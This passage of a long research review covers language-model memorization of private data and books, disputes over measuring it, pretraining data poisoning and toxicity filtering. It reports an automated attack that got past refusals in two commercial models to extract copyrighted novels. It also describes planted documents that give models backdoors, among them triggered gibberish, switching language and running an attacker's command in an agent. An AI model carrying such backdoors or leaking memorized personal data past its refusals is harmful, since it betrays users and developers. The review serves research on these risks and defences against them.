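| Llama 3.2 3B | 329 | 195 (59%) | 548 | 492 (90%) | 388 | 111 (29%) |
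| Qwen2.5 7B | 328 | 210 (64%) | 591 | 479 (81%) | 285 | 54 (19%) |

GPT-J's training text was mostly English, while Llama and Qwen are multilingual. GPT-J reproduced the most items in English, but it lost far more than the other models when the items were translated. Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual training links different versions of the same passage inside a model. In most of their comparisons, the multilingual models' internal activations for an English passage were more similar to those for its translation than to those for an English paraphrase.

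Guessing could explain part of the result here too, because a Twitter handle often resembles its owner's name and translation preserves names. Nobody has confirmed that Llama or Qwen was trained on these passages, and the study did not test contact details that the models could not have seen. Two findings still suggest memorization. Phone numbers are very hard to guess, yet Llama 3.2 3B produced 111 of them from French prompts. Paraphrasing the English text also cut the number of reproduced emails and handles to between a quarter and a third of the original. Correct guesses based on names and employers should have fallen less, because the paraphrases kept the general meaning.

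GPT-J reproduced 16.5% of the phone numbers in English, four times the rate Subramani and colleagues found for a Pythia model of similar size trained on the same corpus. The GPT-J prompts were up to two and a half times as long, and the researchers chose their passages differently. An extraction rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the prompts were and how the passages were chosen.

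If a developer tests only in English whether a model will reveal someone's email address, the test can miss leaks in other languages.

### Near-exact copies

The standard test for memorization counts only exact copies, so it misses a memorized paragraph if the model changes one comma. Checking for every near-copy is difficult because there are so many possibilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Researchers could sample outputs from the model at random and count the close matches, but a reliable estimate can take about 100,000 samples per passage.

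*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less computation, about as much as drawing 20 samples. The program builds many continuations in parallel and keeps the 20 most probable ones after each token. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The sum is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a near-verbatim copy, because the program may have dropped other close matches.

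They applied this to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with a published corpus. They counted a passage as extractable by sampling if each try had at least a 0.1% chance of producing a match.

| Method, with the 32-billion-parameter model | Exact matches | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The method therefore found four times as many passages as the standard test. Rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the training data ended, so the looser test's extra matches were not simply due to chance.

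Cooper and colleagues found 4,324 extractable passages from F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* in the largest version of Llama 2. An exact-match test would have missed 1,606 of them, often because of a difference as small as a space next to a dash. Near-exact matching is useful for books and personal letters, but less so for phone numbers, since a number with one wrong digit belongs to someone else.

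### Books from commercial models

Tests on books have produced much longer copies. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe trying to extract thirteen books from each of four commercial models in 2025. They supplied only a short opening passage, then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after an automated attack bypassed their refusals.

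The researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that closely matched the book and came in the right order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage (words) | Cost of repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
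| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorized more than it reproduced.

None of the four companies has published its training data. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a model could not plausibly reproduce thousands of words of an existing novel by chance, so the text must have been in its training data. As a check, they ran the same test on a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models continued the novel's opening closely enough for the test to proceed.

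These results do not give a rate for books in general. Most of the thirteen were famous titles that the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B had already memorized heavily, and most attempts still recovered no more than 10% of the text. The results apply even less to a private person's blog post, because it probably appears in a corpus far less often than *Harry Potter*, and repetition makes memorization more likely.

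### The dispute over what a match proves

A chatbot will repeat almost any sentence in its prompt if asked to, whether or not the sentence was in its training data, so the repetition is not evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that less obvious cases of mistaking repetition of the prompt for memorization have weakened published research.

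Some researchers test for memorization by searching for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and they treat success as proof. This method worked on Llama 2 with a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues then got the same model to output a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training. Llama 2 may still have memorized the Gretzky quotation, but this method can't prove it.

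Their alternative is to also run every test on comparable text that the model has never seen. They demonstrated this with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 control passages from entries dated after that data ended. For each passage, they gave the model 50 tokens and measured the probability of the correct continuation. The threshold for claiming memorization is the K-th highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down, N is the number of controls, and α is the chosen false-positive rate.

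With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, K is 5, so a passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than the fifth-highest control. If the controls are comparable, an unseen passage has at most a 0.1% chance of scoring that high.

The length of the continuation made a large difference. Under greedy decoding, the rates of exact matches were:

| Length of continuation | Training passages | False-positive rate from controls |
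|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, control passages matched about a quarter as often as training passages. A study without controls would have counted all 7.54% as memorization. At 50 tokens, only one control matched, and it was later found to overlap with the training data.

This result weakens studies that count short matches without controls. Cooper's *Playing Whack-a-Mole* criticises one such paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, because people involved in copyright lawsuits had asked about using it as evidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that commercial models, after further training on novels, reproduced up to 85–90% of some other books. It counted any match of five or more consecutive words and pooled the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts were detailed plot summaries, which could supply many of the matching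 words.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* tries to prevent this by removing matches that also appear in the prompt. It also reports much lower scores for models further trained on synthetic stories. Cooper replies that neither step tests the models on a book they have never seen. One model trained on synthetic stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the paper treats as close to zero. Cooper accepts the paper's longer matches, which run to about 460 words, as genuine extraction.

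Email addresses raise the same problem, since most are much shorter than 50 tokens. But length is only a rough guide to how hard a text is to guess. The chance of guessing an American phone number is about one in ten million even when the area code is known, so a correct number that wasn't in the prompt is strong evidence of memorization. An email address made up of a person's name and employer is much weaker evidence because it is easier to guess.

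Other researchers reject extraction as evidence altogether. Cooper and colleagues cite 2025 papers by Liu and colleagues and by Morris and colleagues, which argue that models can also complete verbatim real text that was not in their training data. A related objection is that a model choosing tokens at random will eventually produce any text.

Defenders of extraction as evidence of memorization argue that a model may complete a text missing from its training data because it memorized a near-copy. For example, a corpus may lack one version of a news story but contain another. They also argue that text from outside the training data typically takes far more tries to produce than memorized text. When Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from outside Pythia's training data, practically none had even a 10% chance of appearing within 50,000 tries, while many training passages needed only a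 few.

Cooper co-authored most of the recent extraction studies described here, so some of the criticism applies to Cooper's earlier work. Hayes and colleagues had compared training emails with unseen ones, but only as an informal check. Ahmed and colleagues used a single unseen novel, though their 100-word minimum makes chance matches much less likely.

### Memorized text that nobody could extract in practice

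Cooper and colleagues also compared whole books, pairing titles from Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. They removed quotations from older works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel, and then used the highest passage score in each later book as the threshold.

The probability thresholds for 50-token passages were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens is an average of 38% per token, which is high for text that a model has not seen. By these thresholds, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Each threshold depends on a single control book, so it does not guarantee a particular false-positive rate.

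A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries to extract with 95% confidence. At a thousand tries a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and someone could realistically extract it. With a limit of 100,000 tries per passage, the extractable part of *The Da Vinci Code* falls to 12.3% for exact matches.

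For privacy, the smaller figure is a better guide to how much text an attacker could get by sampling. The larger one still matters to a developer deciding whether to release a model's parameters, because a better extraction method could recover more of the stored text.

### Why extraction rates don't give the share of private data at risk

The number of passages that researchers extract depends heavily on how they search. *Quantifying memorization across neural language models* notes that the roughly 600 examples extracted from GPT-2 showed memorization of only 0.00000015% of its training data. It also found that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of The Pile. The models and corpora differ, but the GPT-2 figure had to be tiny because people had inspected only 1,800 samples.

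Researchers also cannot simply apply a measured reproduction rate to a whole corpus. Subramani and colleagues estimate that The Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses, and their largest model reproduced 19.6% of the addresses they tested. Multiplying the two gives about 2.5 million, but the test covered only about 214 addresses from five kinds of source. The result would also count appearances of addresses rather than people.

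These tests focus on text that software can match character by character. If a model revealed the Ohio man's bipolar disorder in different words, tests for exact or near-exact copies would miss it. The tests also usually require the original passage. An attacker who has the sister's post can read the man's number there, but someone who remembers only its opening might need the model to get the number, especially after she has taken the post down.

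With closed models, outsiders usually don't know which passages to test. They can try famous books, because those are almost certainly in the training data, but they have no list of the blog posts or leaked documents that a company used. If the Ohio man asks a commercial chatbot for his number and it refuses, he can't tell whether the developer filtered out his sister's post or the model has memorized it and the service is blocking the answer.

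## Training experiments with inserted documents: when a larger corpus protects and when it does not

Extraction tests start with a finished model, so it is hard to tell whether the model reproduces a passage because it appears many times in the corpus or because the text is easy to predict. Researchers can separate these causes by training two models, one on a corpus with chosen documents inserted a known number of times and one on the same corpus without the insertions, and comparing them.

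To test whether a larger corpus protects a model, researchers repeat the experiment with the same inserted documents and more ordinary text. If the effect weakens, the extra text has diluted it. They have found clear dilution in experiments with private text but almost none in those with planted documents.

### Private text in the Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens of filtered web text from DCLM. For each combination they trained one model with inserted text and one without, eight in all. The inserted text included book passages, chat logs, test questions, cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and biographies generated from a template. Each biography had nine details, such as a birthplace, a university, an email address and a random identification number.

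The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and the texts with no copies served as controls. This let them run thousands of small experiments in a single training run instead of retraining a model for every passage. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 documents that already matched an inserted text. They also trained three models with only one category of insertion each. These behaved like the model trained with all the insertions, so the insertions had apparently not interfered with each other.

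On nearly all tests, the 8-billion-parameter model remembered less when the same number of copies was placed in the larger corpus. A likely reason is that the copies were farther apart, which gave the model more time to forget each one before it trained on the next. Sixteen copies average one every 6 billion tokens in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and one every 31 billion in a corpus of 500 billion.

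Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Comparing two corpus sizes can show the direction of the effect, but not whether a corpus five times as large requires exactly five times as many copies to create the same risk.

If the rule does hold, it is good news for the Ohio woman's brother. Fifty copies of her post in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be as frequent as a third of a copy in Hubble's smaller corpus. The rule is much less reassuring for the owner of the access key that Truffle Security found 57,029 times in Common Crawl. If every copy survived filtering, the key would be as frequent in the 15-trillion-token corpus as a text with 380 copies in Hubble's smaller corpus, which is more than the highest number that Wei and colleagues tested.

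### What counts as a repetition

When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, the larger model could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt included most of the rest. It succeeded much less often when the prompt contained only the person's name. The success rate also varied by type of detail, with different patterns for occupations, email addresses and identification numbers. A model can therefore memorize only some of the facts on a page.

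Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of each biography, and these models could still supply the personal details. When each biography had many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded versions did better when given only a name than the one trained on exact copies. Deduplication would probably keep several differently worded pages about the same person, and those pages can reinforce the same facts.

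The experiment with chat logs tested whether a model could connect a username with traits its owner had only hinted at. Given a username, the models did little better than chance at choosing the right description of the person. Given a description, they chose the right username from ten options 34% of the time at best, for chats with 64 copies. This effect is weak, but it shows that removing explicit personal facts may not remove everything a model can infer.

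The 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model when trained on the same number of copies of an inserted document, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. A developer who enlarges the corpus and the model together may therefore lose some of the protection that the extra text provides.

The number of copies needed to detect memorization depends on the test. For Wikipedia passages, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted training text better than the controls at 4 copies, but a test of verbatim recall showed a difference only at 16. Wei and colleagues say their basic tests give a minimum estimate of what the models remember.

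### Early and late placement

To test the effect of timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and inserted the sensitive text only during a particular half or quarter of training. When they inserted it all in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of it. Versions saved earlier in training showed that the model had memorized the text and then forgotten it. When they inserted it all in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the same text was spread evenly across training.

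Wei and colleagues recommend that developers place sensitive data early in training. A developer who can recognise a particular document as sensitive can usually delete it, so the advice is more useful for whole sources, such as lightly filtered web pages that are likely to contain personal data nobody has found.

Current practice partly follows this order, though for other reasons. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many developers give more weight to high-quality text towards the end of pretraining. This moves much of the ordinary web to the earlier stages, but a well-written page about a private person may appear late in training, when the model is most likely to retain it.

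### How much a model can store

A model's limited storage is another reason to expect dilution. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures this limit in bits. A model that gives the correct next token a probability p needs −log₂ p bits to encode it, so it needs fewer bits for a passage it predicts well. The paper measures memorization as the number of bits the trained model saves compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If the reference model needs 200 bits for a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits.

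To find the maximum amount a model can memorize, researchers trained small models on random tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, which made 704 bits for a sequence of 64 tokens. As the researchers added sequences, the amount a model memorized rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorized about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences.

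Dividing such totals by the number of parameters gave an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when training used 16-bit numbers and 3.83 when it used 32-bit numbers. Morris and colleagues put the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2, using a different method.

For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the average capacity per token is

3.6 × N / D bits

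The average therefore depends only on the number of training tokens per parameter:

| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Capacity per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 billion | 12.5 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 500 billion | 62.5 | 0.058 |
| 8 | 2 trillion | 250 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.002 |
| 405 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 0.093 |

If a model divided its capacity evenly across its training data, at 0.002 bits per token, a 50-token passage would get about a tenth of a bit. The model could not memorize anyone's phone number, because a random ten-digit number contains about 33 bits.

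The table also shows why corpus growth alone is a poor guide to protection. Llama 3's largest model was trained on nearly eight times as many tokens as an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion, yet it has over six times as much capacity per token. The capacity figures are extrapolations, because the models in the capacity experiments had at most 20 million parameters.

### Why the average misleads

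Models do not divide their capacity evenly across their training data, so a model could have plenty of room to store a small part of a corpus even if almost all of the corpus left no trace. By this estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model can store 28.8 billion bits, and a million phone numbers would take up only about 0.1% of that.

To see which text a model memorizes most, Morris and colleagues trained one with 20 million parameters on more English web text than it could store, after removing all duplicates. The sequences it memorized most were usually those with the rarest words. All but three of the twenty most memorized sequences contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token.

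No text appeared twice in this experiment, so repetition cannot explain the result. A rare surname or a random access key might take up a disproportionate amount of the model's capacity for the same reason, although the experiment did not test personal data or credentials. Hubble shows that repeated text also takes up extra capacity. A page that is both unusual and widely copied may therefore be at far greater risk of being memorized than the average suggests.

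The paper's more reassuring results have the same limitation. For models with at least 100 training tokens per parameter, Morris and colleagues predict that a standard test cannot determine whether an average text was in the training data. They also found that a model trained on enough deduplicated text completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. They attribute the remaining correct completions to what the model learned about the language in general.

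OLMo 2, by contrast, completed Wikipedia passages from its training data far more often than unseen ones. Repetition probably explains part of the difference, since real corpora keep many of the kind of repeated passages that Morris and colleagues had removed.

### The 250-document experiment

Attackers plant documents to influence what a model learns, so a developer would benefit if a larger corpus diluted their effect. Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could realistically place.

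In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted fixed numbers of documents in training corpora of different sizes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model saw over twenty times as much text as the smallest. They spread 100, 250 or 500 planted documents randomly through the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

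The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it succeeded at every model size. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity and considered a rise of 50 enough for noticeable gibberish. All the models trained with 250 or 500 documents finished with a rise above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

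Souly and colleagues repeated each training run three times. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models. The number of planted documents still predicted success much better than their share of the corpus. In most runs, the behaviour appeared after the model had seen a similar number of planted documents, however much ordinary text came between them.

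Souly and colleagues found a similar result for a different behaviour when they continued training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The training data included planted documents meant to make the model switch from English to German after a certain phrase. They varied the share of these documents from 0.1% to 5%, but the number of them again largely determined whether the model learned to switch. In further post-training experiments, increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

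When the Pythia model continued training on clean text, the language switch became less reliable. How quickly this happened depended on how the planted documents had been distributed. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish behaviour learned in pretraining would survive post-training.

### Later tests of planted documents

Hu and colleagues tested that in 2026 with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to operate a computer from the command line. Documents planted in the pretraining data were meant to make the models run an attacker's command under certain conditions. Each model was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from planted documents, and then post-trained on clean data.

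The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the command:

| Parameters (billions) | Success with an easier condition | Success with a harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The corpus and the number of planted documents stayed the same, so the increase from row to row comes from the larger models. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal any problem.

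The largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts under the harder condition when 2,500 planted documents made up 0.0005% of its training tokens. A comparable run with 0.1% planted text reached 20.0%. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough for gibberish, so the number of documents needed depends on the behaviour. The exact figures at low rates are unreliable, because the 1.4% comes from one training run and a higher rate of 0.01% produced only 0.8%.

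Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a subtler effect, a preference for one company over a competitor. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter and set the planted text at fixed shares of the corpus. Larger models therefore received more planted tokens at the same share, which makes it possible to compare the influence of the share and the amount. In the table, the token counts follow from the sizes of the corpora, and the last column gives the increase in how often the model preferred the favoured company, before post-training:

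| Model parameters | Share planted | Planted tokens | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 |

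At the same share of 0.001%, the effect ranges from 3.0 to 11.2 points. It usually varies much less between models that saw similar amounts of planted text, even when one corpus was over ten times as large as the other. The results for 520,000 and 600,000 tokens fit this pattern less well, but overall it supports the finding of Souly and colleagues with a different behaviour. A limitation of both this experiment and their main one is that the larger corpora were used to train larger models.

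Post-training removed most of this preference, especially in the larger models. At a planted share of 0.1%, the 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 of 19.0. Hu and colleagues found instead that the planted behaviour survived best in their largest model. Their models showed this behaviour only under a condition missing from the clean post-training data, so post-training had little opportunity to correct it. A general preference between companies can affect many ordinary answers, which may make it easier for post-training to remove by accident.

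### Damage to general quality and medical answers

Some planted or corrupted text makes a model worse in general instead of teaching it a specific behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when a share ε of their training tokens was corrupted. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

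Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. If the number of corrupted documents stayed the same while the corpus grew tenfold, ε would fall tenfold and the formula would give 10ᵃ times less damage, provided that C and a did not change.

The experiments do not fully establish that prediction. Halder and colleagues compared different shares at the same amount of training, so doubling the share also doubles the number of corrupted tokens. They also found that C and a change as training continues and as models grow. Still, a smooth decline in overall quality is very different from the gibberish behaviour, which appeared with 250 documents but not with 100.

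False medical claims fall in between, since each concerns a particular subject but can affect many answers. For a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues added medical misinformation to a widely used training dataset. According to NYU Langone, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful medical answers. The US health research agency AHRQ also warns in its summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), that even small amounts of misinformation could endanger patients.

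Standard tests may not reveal the problem, because they cover a broad range of medicine while the false claims may concern only a few treatments. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes what appears to be the same experiment and notes that corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks.

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 150 million tokens, or about 214,000 documents at 700 tokens each. An attacker might not need that many. If false medical claims behave like the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted, a much smaller share could have the same effect in a larger corpus. Testing this would require keeping the number of false articles constant while changing the amount of ordinary text.

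### The Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, a Russian network of websites called Pravda may be trying to influence models. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The article cites a report by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, which concluded that the network's main goal was probably to influence AI systems, because it seemed to make little effort to reach human readers.

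NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network. Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of their responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%. Seven of the chatbots cited specific Pravda articles.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found much less repetition. In April 2025, researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, several times each and from two countries. Only 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, and four of those answers used them to support the claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

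Nearly all the references to Pravda came in response to narrow questions about subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers therefore attribute the references to gaps in reliable information, which they call data voids, rather than to successful manipulation. These explanations can overlap, because a network that publishes millions of articles can fill such gaps deliberately. The study was small, and the researchers call it preliminary.

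Neither audit shows that Pravda articles changed a model during pretraining. The chatbots could search the web, so a chatbot that cites a specific article may have found it that way. To detect an effect from training, researchers would have to test the models with search turned off, and ideally compare versions trained with and without the articles.

The amount of text would not be an obstacle. If all 3.6 million articles entered a corpus of 21 billion documents, they would make up about 0.017% of it. But they cover many different claims, and it is unclear how many would survive filtering and deduplication.

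### Why dilution works for biographies but hardly for planted behaviour

Differences in model size explain some of the contrast. Wei and colleagues compared the same model on two corpora, while Souly and colleagues enlarged the model along with the corpus. Larger models learn more from each example, so the increase in size may have offset the dilution. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, among models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from small amounts of poisoned data in later training.

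The capacity estimate fits this explanation. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of any size has about 0.18 bits of capacity per token. Hubble's larger model had 0.29 bits per token with the smaller corpus and 0.058 with the larger one.

But model size cannot be the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues also trained each of their two smaller models on amounts of text that differed by up to a factor of four, and 250 documents worked at every amount, whereas Wei and colleagues found clear dilution with a fivefold difference.

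The tests may also differ in how easily they reveal dilution. All the models that received 250 planted documents ended far above the threshold for counting output as gibberish, so the attack might still succeed after a moderate weakening. With biographies, dilution is easiest to see at intermediate numbers of copies, where the model recalls some details and misses others. Training models on 100 to 250 planted documents in corpora of different sizes would show whether the minimum number needed for a successful attack rises with corpus size.

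The spacing between copies suggests that the two findings may even be compatible:

| Inserted text | Corpus (tokens) | Average distance between copies or documents (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 copies of a biography | 100 billion | 6 billion |
| 16 copies of a biography | 500 billion | 31 billion |
| 256 copies of a biography | 500 billion | 2 billion |
| 250 planted documents | 260 billion | 1 billion |
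| 250 planted documents (not tested) | 15 trillion | 60 billion |

Even in the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used, the planted documents were closer together than the copies of Hubble's most repeated biographies in the 500-billion-token corpus. The models may not have trained on enough other text between planted documents to forget them. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the average distance between planted documents would be 60 billion tokens, somewhat less than the 75 billion tokens of clean text after which Hubble's 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten everything inserted in the first quarter of its training. Larger models may remember for longer, so this comparison is only a reason to test whether they would forget planted documents in a corpus that large.

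What the model has to learn probably matters too. A biography contains many separate facts, and ordinary text is full of other people with similar names, jobs and universities, which could interfere with learning those facts. The gibberish documents all teach one simple association with a phrase that hardly occurs elsewhere, so most clean text contains nothing that conflicts with it. This would fit Morris and colleagues' finding that unusual text leaves the strongest traces. However, the language switch in the Pythia model faded during further clean training, so even a simple planted association can be forgotten.

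### How far the results reach towards 15 trillion tokens

Nobody has tested either finding at that scale. Hubble's largest corpus was 1/30 that size, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their models and commercial ones. The largest corpus in the 250-document study was about 1/58 that size, and the one Hu and colleagues used was less than 1/100.

A random sample of a million documents would not reliably detect the planted documents needed to produce gibberish, whether or not the number required grows with the corpus. If the number stayed the same, 250 documents would be enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If it grew in proportion to the corpus from the largest run that Souly and colleagues tested, it would be about 14,400, which is still only one in 1.5 million in a corpus of 21 billion documents. Results from Hu and colleagues suggest that more complicated behaviours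 may need far more.

For private text, the protection from a larger corpus depends largely on how the corpus grows. Hubble's larger corpus had more of other text but the same number of copies of the private text. Adding later crawls of the same websites also adds copies of pages that are still online if developers remove duplicates only within each crawl, as FineWeb's did. If the copies of a blog post increase as fast as the corpus, the extra tokens do not reduce its relative frequency. Training on the same corpus twice doesn't reduce it either, because the model also sees the private text twice.

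## Experiments that remove or rewrite toxic text

Adding more web pages to a corpus does not dilute toxic text, because the new pages contain toxic text too. A developer can remove the toxic text, rewrite it, or leave it in and rely on post-training. Researchers have compared these choices by training models on different versions of the same corpus. The results depend partly on whether they test how a model continues a text, how it responds to a request, or how it behaves after further training.

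### Filtering by toxicity score

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and The Pile. For the toxicity experiments, they scored documents with Perspective, a classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats and obscenity, and removed those that scored above a chosen threshold.

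The strictest filters produced the models that wrote the least toxic text. But those models were also the worst at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning, which here means further training on labelled examples. The best at recognising it came from the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents. Filtering C4 for toxicity also affected how well the models answered ordinary questions:

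| Documents removed | Text kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Longpre and colleagues note that the losses may come from having less training text. That can't easily explain why removing the least toxic 8% of the text helped while removing the most toxic 5% hurt. However, the team had the resources for only one training run per version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

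Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in The Pile, but they also scored high for quality. Leaving books out made models less likely to write toxic text and slightly worse at recognising it. Applying a quality filter to C4 improved most results but made models write more toxic text.

Longpre and colleagues advise developers to preserve a model's ability to recognise toxic text and to control what it writes at a later stage.

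### Whose writing a blocklist removes

A cruder filter can remove some people's writing far more often than others'. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without filtering by its list of obscenities to see what the list had removed. It had removed 8% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the rest about 430, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

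In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The filter was more likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity, and some of the removed documents that mentioned a sexual orientation discussed same-sex marriage.

Dodge and colleagues also used a statistical model, built from 60 million tweets and US census data, to estimate which variety of English each document was in:

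| Most likely variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The exact rates are uncertain because web pages differ from tweets. One likely cause of the gap is that the list includes a slur that many Black Americans use among themselves without offence. By the same estimate, the filter reduced African American English from about 0.11% of documents to 0.07%.

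Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists. They expect models trained on blocklist-filtered corpora to work less well for the people whose writing was removed, but they did not train any models to test this. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted tweets in African American English badly, which fits their expectation, although its training data was filtered for educational value.

### Toxic forum text that made models easier to correct

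Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger argument against removal in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They propose that a model trained on some toxic text can end up less toxic because developers can correct it more easily afterwards.

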